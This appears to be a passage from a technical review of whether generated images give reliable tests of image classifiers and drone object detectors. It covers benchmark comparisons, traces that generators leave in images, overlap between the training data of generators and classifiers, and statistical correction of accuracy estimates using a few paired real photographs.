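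The rival explanation is that the generated weather is too mild. In the main benchmark, people could clearly see the requested shift in only about half of the pictures at scale 1.5, so it isn't surprising that a classifier still did well there. The pictures for the OOD-CV comparison may show somewhat stronger weather, because the adapter was active for 85% of the denoising steps instead of 75%. Dünkel and colleagues show the five generated pictures closest to each of two real photographs, and these resemble the photographs. This shows that the generated set contains some pictures like the photographs, but the typical picture could still be much milder.

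Both explanations may be partly right. A useful check would be to test the same ResNet-50 on clear-weather photographs from the same source as the weather photographs. If it scored 72% on those, weather would lower its accuracy by only a few points, and the generated test might be about right. If it scored 95%, the generated weather would be far too mild.

There is better evidence that the style shifts have something in common with real ones. Dünkel and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on an equal mix of CNS-Bench pictures and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real paintings, cartoons, sculptures and similar images, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. But training on generated images can help even if they are much easier to classify than real ones, so the improvement doesn't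 establish that they make a good test.

### Choosing a detector for drones

In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether generated drone images lead to the same choice of model as real ones. They tested object detectors, not classifiers. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, so it can make errors that a classifier can't, such as drawing a box where there is no object.

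In one case, the task was to find debris on roads. The real test set had 76 images with 417 pieces of debris, and the synthetic set had 200 images with 1,101 pieces. To make the synthetic images, Zhi and colleagues took frames from drone videos of city roads and had an image editor, Nano Banana Pro, add the debris. A multimodal model and then a person rejected poor results, and annotators drew the correct boxes by hand. The researchers scored each detector by

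F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct boxes, FP the number of boxes that match no debris (false positives) and FN the number of missed pieces.

| Detector | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False positives per image, real | False positives per image, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
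| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

All four detectors scored lower on the synthetic images, but their order stayed the same. Gemini came first in all 10,000 random resamples of each set. Its lead on the real images was 0.2, so even a rather distorted test would probably have ranked it first. The order of the other three is much less certain. No difference between them was statistically clear on both sets, and random subsets of 76 synthetic images reproduced the full order only 71% of the time.

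False positives account for most of the lost score. With the same number of false positives per image as on the real set, Rex-Omni would have scored 0.48 on the synthetic images, slightly above its score on the real ones. Gemini and LocateAnything would have recovered most of their losses, and Qwen3-VL about half. Zhi and colleagues don't explain the extra false positives. The editor may have added clutter that resembles debris. The annotators may also have overlooked some generated debris, in which case some of the boxes counted as false positives were correct.

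In the other case, the synthetic images changed the choice of detector. The test compared four detectors on eight kinds of road user, such as cars, vans and pedestrians. The real test set was 1,610 images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, and the synthetic one was 446 images from a different generator. The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, produces fewer false positives and draws tighter boxes.

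| Detector | AP, real | Rank, real | AP, synthetic | Rank, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 1 | 26.37 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 2 | 39.12 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 3 | 31.37 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 4 | 31.23 | 3 |

Faster R-CNN ranked first on the real images but last on the synthetic ones, while the other three detectors kept their order. This reversal is less certain than it looks, because the four scores on real images lie within 2.2 points of one another and Zhi and colleagues calculated no margins of error for this case. If the detectors are about equally good on real images, choosing RF-DETR would do little harm, but its 13-point lead over Faster R-CNN on the synthetic images would still be misleading.

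The generator may not be the main cause of the change. The synthetic images show fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescues and street vendors, which VisDrone was not made to cover. Zhi and colleagues also had 194 real images of those five situations, but used them only to compare the contents of the sets. Testing the detectors on those real images would have been a fairer check on the generator.

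The real and synthetic images did differ greatly in content. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real images of illegal parking and in none of the synthetic ones. Small objects were also scarce in the synthetic images. Zhi and colleagues set a size threshold that a quarter of the real objects fall below. In the scenes of fishing, parking and water rescue, only about 1% of the synthetic objects or fewer fell below it. Small objects are hard to detect, so their scarcity may be one reason that every detector scored higher on the synthetic set, although the study doesn't test this.

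### How hard ordinary generated pictures are

The synthetic images were harder than the real ones in the debris case and easier in the traffic case. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) measured how hard generated images are when they aren't meant to be strange. They used three recent generators, FLUX.2, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image, to make 60,000 pictures of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The prompts combine ordinary settings, viewpoints, lighting and actions, and a fifth of them add a difficulty such as slight blur. The researchers then shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images.

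They tested 17 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, then trained each one further on the generated pictures and tested it again. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Photographs, before | Generated, before | Photographs, after | Generated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 98.83 | 96.86 | 94.50 | 99.79 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 98.47 | 96.71 | 92.60 | 99.88 |
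| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 98.28 | 96.40 | 73.63 | 99.81 |
| ViT-Base/16 | 94.97 | 92.77 | 95.12 | 99.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.66 | 84.73 | 52.02 | 98.73 |

Before the extra training, the best classifiers lost only about 2 points on the generated pictures. Pictures from recent generators can therefore be almost as easy to classify as photographs by default, and a high score on them is little evidence of how well a classifier copes with unusual conditions. This small loss also makes it less likely that ImageNet-D's losses of up to 60 points came simply from using generated images, especially since selecting ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way also produced very low scores. The comparison is limited, however, because shrinking the pictures to 32 pixels removes many fine flaws, and CIFAR-10's ten broad classes don't require fine distinctions such as telling a fly from a bee.

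The loss also depends on a classifier's earlier training. Ten classifiers, including Swin-Base, had first trained on some version of ImageNet. Nine of them lost between 1.8 and 4.3 points, and the tenth, MNASNet, lost 7.4. The other seven classifiers, which started from pretrained CIFAR-10 weights, lost 7.4 to 9.1 points. ResNet-50's 9-point drop may therefore reflect its narrow training more than any fault in the images.

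The ranking changed much less than the scores. The same three classifiers ranked highest on both sets, and the rank correlation across all 17, calculated from the published scores, is 0.95 (1 would mean the same order). Much of this correlation comes from the gap between strong and weak classifiers. Among the seven with ready-made CIFAR-10 weights, which score within 1.3 points of one another on photographs, the correlation is only 0.53.

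After the extra training, scores on generated pictures became a poor guide to scores on photographs. ResNet-50 and ViT-Base/16 were about 1 point apart on the generated pictures and 43 points apart on photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) warns that people who select models on synthetic data alone can't notice such a failure. The failure isn't inevitable, because in that paper's experiment on eight kinds of big cat and bear, classifiers trained only on generated images had somewhat related error rates on generated images and photographs. But a generated test is a risky way to compare classifiers if any of them has trained on pictures from the same generators.

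### Traces that the generator leaves

A generated picture may convince people even if a computer can still detect that it is generated. Khan and colleagues retrained their 17 classifiers to separate GenSyn10 pictures from CIFAR-10 photographs, and accuracy ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, even at 32 by 32 pixels. Accuracy fell to between 79% and 96% on pictures from a generator that was not used in training, so the traces that the classifiers detect differ between generators.

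One source of these traces is the autoencoder, the part of a model such as Stable Diffusion that compresses images and turns the result back into pixels. Every picture from the generator has come out of the decoder, so compressing and decoding it again changes it very little. A photograph changes more. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measures this with

s(v) = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

where R(v) is picture v after another pass through the autoencoder, and φ gives the features of a picture in an intermediate layer of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. A high s means that the picture barely changed and is probably generated.

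The trace is specific to the exact decoder. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of photographs, the right decoder identified 94–100% of pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, while nearly identical decoders identified only 7–42%. The trace is also fragile. Pandey trained other detectors to recognise the same kind of trace. Either resizing a picture once and saving it as a JPEG or blurring it slightly lowered their scores by 19 to 27 points.

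None of this shows that the trace makes a classifier less accurate. Its effect may be small, because the trace is much weaker in DINOv3's final layer than in the middle ones, and ordinary classifiers base their answer on the final layer. Classifiers also lost almost no accuracy on LANCE's reconstructions, which had been through Stable Diffusion's decoder. Still, a researcher can easily remove the difference by passing the reference photographs through the same autoencoder as the generated pictures.

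File handling can also create a difference. Pandey found that every real photograph in Chameleon, a benchmark for detecting generated images, is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is. On another benchmark, the choice between downscaling and cropping the photographs to match the generated images determined whether Pandey's detector beat a rival. Researchers who compare a classifier's accuracy on photographs and generated images should resize and compress both the same way.

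Generated pictures differ from real ones in having artefacts, and the generator may also draw the wrong content. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) separated these two problems in a study of training data, *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They added noise of strength γ to real photographs from the web and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. The resulting pictures look like the originals but have the generator's artefacts, which become worse as γ increases. The researchers then trained CLIP on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs.

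For ImageNet's broad classes, the artefacts made little difference until γ reached 0.5. For types of aircraft, even the weakest artefacts lowered accuracy. But at γ = 0.5, training on the altered aircraft photographs worked much better than training on fully generated pictures, so errors in what the generated pictures showed also mattered. Stable Diffusion often gave the Airbus A320 the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. In a test set, such a picture would be mislabelled, and most human annotators would miss the error.

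These results concern training, and artefacts may affect testing differently. But the same procedure would also work as a control in a test. A researcher could pass the reference photographs through it at several values of γ and plot the drop in a classifier's accuracy at each. ImageNet-E's reconstruction control resembles one point on this curve, and CLIP lost more than twice as much accuracy in that control as ResNet-50. The harm from artefacts can therefore differ enough between models to affect a ranking.

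### Generators and classifiers with the same origins

The generator, the filter and the classifier may also have been trained on the same images. In Geng and colleagues' study, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the version of CLIP that they fine-tuned had both been trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. Another version of CLIP encoded the generator's prompts, and the researchers used CLIP similarity to keep the 30% of images that best matched each class.

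This overlap could hide errors in a test. Suppose captions on the web use a word mostly for one kind of object, while the class also includes another kind. The generator will usually draw the common kind, and CLIP will recognise it. If the generator draws the rare kind, CLIP may give the picture a low score, and the filter will remove it. The finished test would then contain few of the pictures on which CLIP fails, and CLIP would look more accurate than it is.

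The overlap doesn't always favour CLIP. On ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 75% and a ResNet-18 trained on it scores 71.5%. But on CNS-Bench's unshifted pictures, ResNet-18 scores 90% and CLIP 87%, even though CLIP was used in the filtering. CNS-Bench matches its pictures to ImageNet's training photographs, which probably helps ResNet-18 more than web data and filtering help CLIP. Any of these links between the test and a model's training can change the ranking.

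Checking for overlap requires knowing the generator's training data. Geng and colleagues note that, at the time, the first versions of Stable Diffusion were the only modern text-to-image generators whose training data was public. For other generators, researchers can build the same test with two or three of them and see whether the ranking stays the same. A stable ranking still isn't proof, because all the generators may have learned from similar web pages. Using a filter unrelated to any of the tested models, or having people check a random sample of rejected pictures, would remove another link between the test and the models.

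### Correcting the result with a few photographs

A biased test can still be useful if someone measures the bias. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining many cheap predictions with a few expensive real results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used it to combine simulated robot trials with real ones. For a classifier, the formula becomes

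estimated accuracy = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers N generated pictures without a matching photograph, and fⱼ is 1 if the classifier gets picture j right and 0 if it doesn't. The second sum covers n pairs of a photograph and its generated counterpart, where Yᵢ is the result for the photograph and fᵢ is the result for the generated picture. This second term, the rectifier, is the average difference between real and generated results.

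Suppose a city has summer photographs of 5,100 benches and wants to know how well a classifier will recognise them in snow. An image editor adds snow to all 5,100 photographs. After a real snowfall, someone photographs 100 of the benches, chosen at random, from the same positions. The classifier recognises 88% of the other 5,000 benches in the edited pictures. The table shows its results on the 100 pairs of edited and real snow photographs.

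| | Edited picture right | Edited picture wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph right | 68 | 2 |
| Photograph wrong | 17 | 13 |

The classifier gets 70% of the photographs and 85% of the edited pictures right, so the rectifier is 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15. Its estimated accuracy in real snow is 0.88 − 0.15 = 0.73, or 73%, far below the 88% estimated from the edited pictures alone.

The edited pictures also make the estimate slightly more precise. Y − f is 1 for 2 pairs, −1 for 17 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.19 − 0.15² = 0.1675. The standard error of the estimate is then

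√(0.1675/100 + 0.88 × 0.12/5,000) = 4.1 points

With the 100 photographs alone, it would be 4.6 points. Matching the precision without the edited pictures would take about 124 photographs. Badithela and colleagues report a similar saving for robots, 20–25% of the real trials.

The benefit depends on how well the generated pictures predict the results on their own photographs, because

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f)

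If the results in each pair were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would rise to 5.8 points, higher than without the edited pictures. Control variates, a related method, avoid this by giving the generated results less weight when they predict the real results poorly. In *Sim2Val* (2025), 138 pairs of real and simulated driving scenes gave the same precision as 807 real scenes alone. The simulator reconstructed the actual drives, and the correlation was 0.995, compared with 0.52 in the bench example.

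The photographs must also represent the whole set. Badithela and colleagues draw all their test situations from one source and randomly choose which to use in real trials. If the photographer visited only benches beside cleared paths, the rectifier would measure the error in light snow, and the estimate for the whole city could be badly wrong. Without the pairing, photographs of 100 unrelated benches from the same city could still show that the edited pictures are too easy, but the edited pictures would add no precision.

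The same formula can check a ranking. Y and f then stand for the difference between two classifiers' results on a picture (1 if only the first is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise), and the formula estimates the first classifier's accuracy on photographs minus the second's.

Generated pictures are hard to pair with real photographs when they are made from prompts alone. One way to get pairs is to start from the photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* used a vision-language model to describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs, then used four generators to make new pictures from the descriptions. The additional unpaired pictures would also need descriptions of scenes from the same source, because invented prompts could describe easier or harder scenes.

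Sometimes there are no photographs of the condition. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes estimating the gap from other tasks that have both real and synthetic data. A researcher might use the gaps measured in fog and rain to set a margin of error for snow. This works only if there is no reason to expect an unusual gap for snow, which is hard to verify without photographs of snow.

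The gap between results on generated images and on photographs can differ greatly between classes. In *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025), a classifier answers with a list of possible classes, calibrated to contain the right class at a chosen rate. For the ImageNet class "admiral", which is a butterfly, the list contained the right class 93.6% of the time after calibration on photographs, but only 0.1% of the time after calibration on generated images. The generator may have drawn naval officers instead of butterflies. For barracouta, a fish, the figures were 95.3% and 99.9%. A correction measured across all classes would be badly wrong for the butterflies, so a researcher who cares about a particular class needs photographs of that class.
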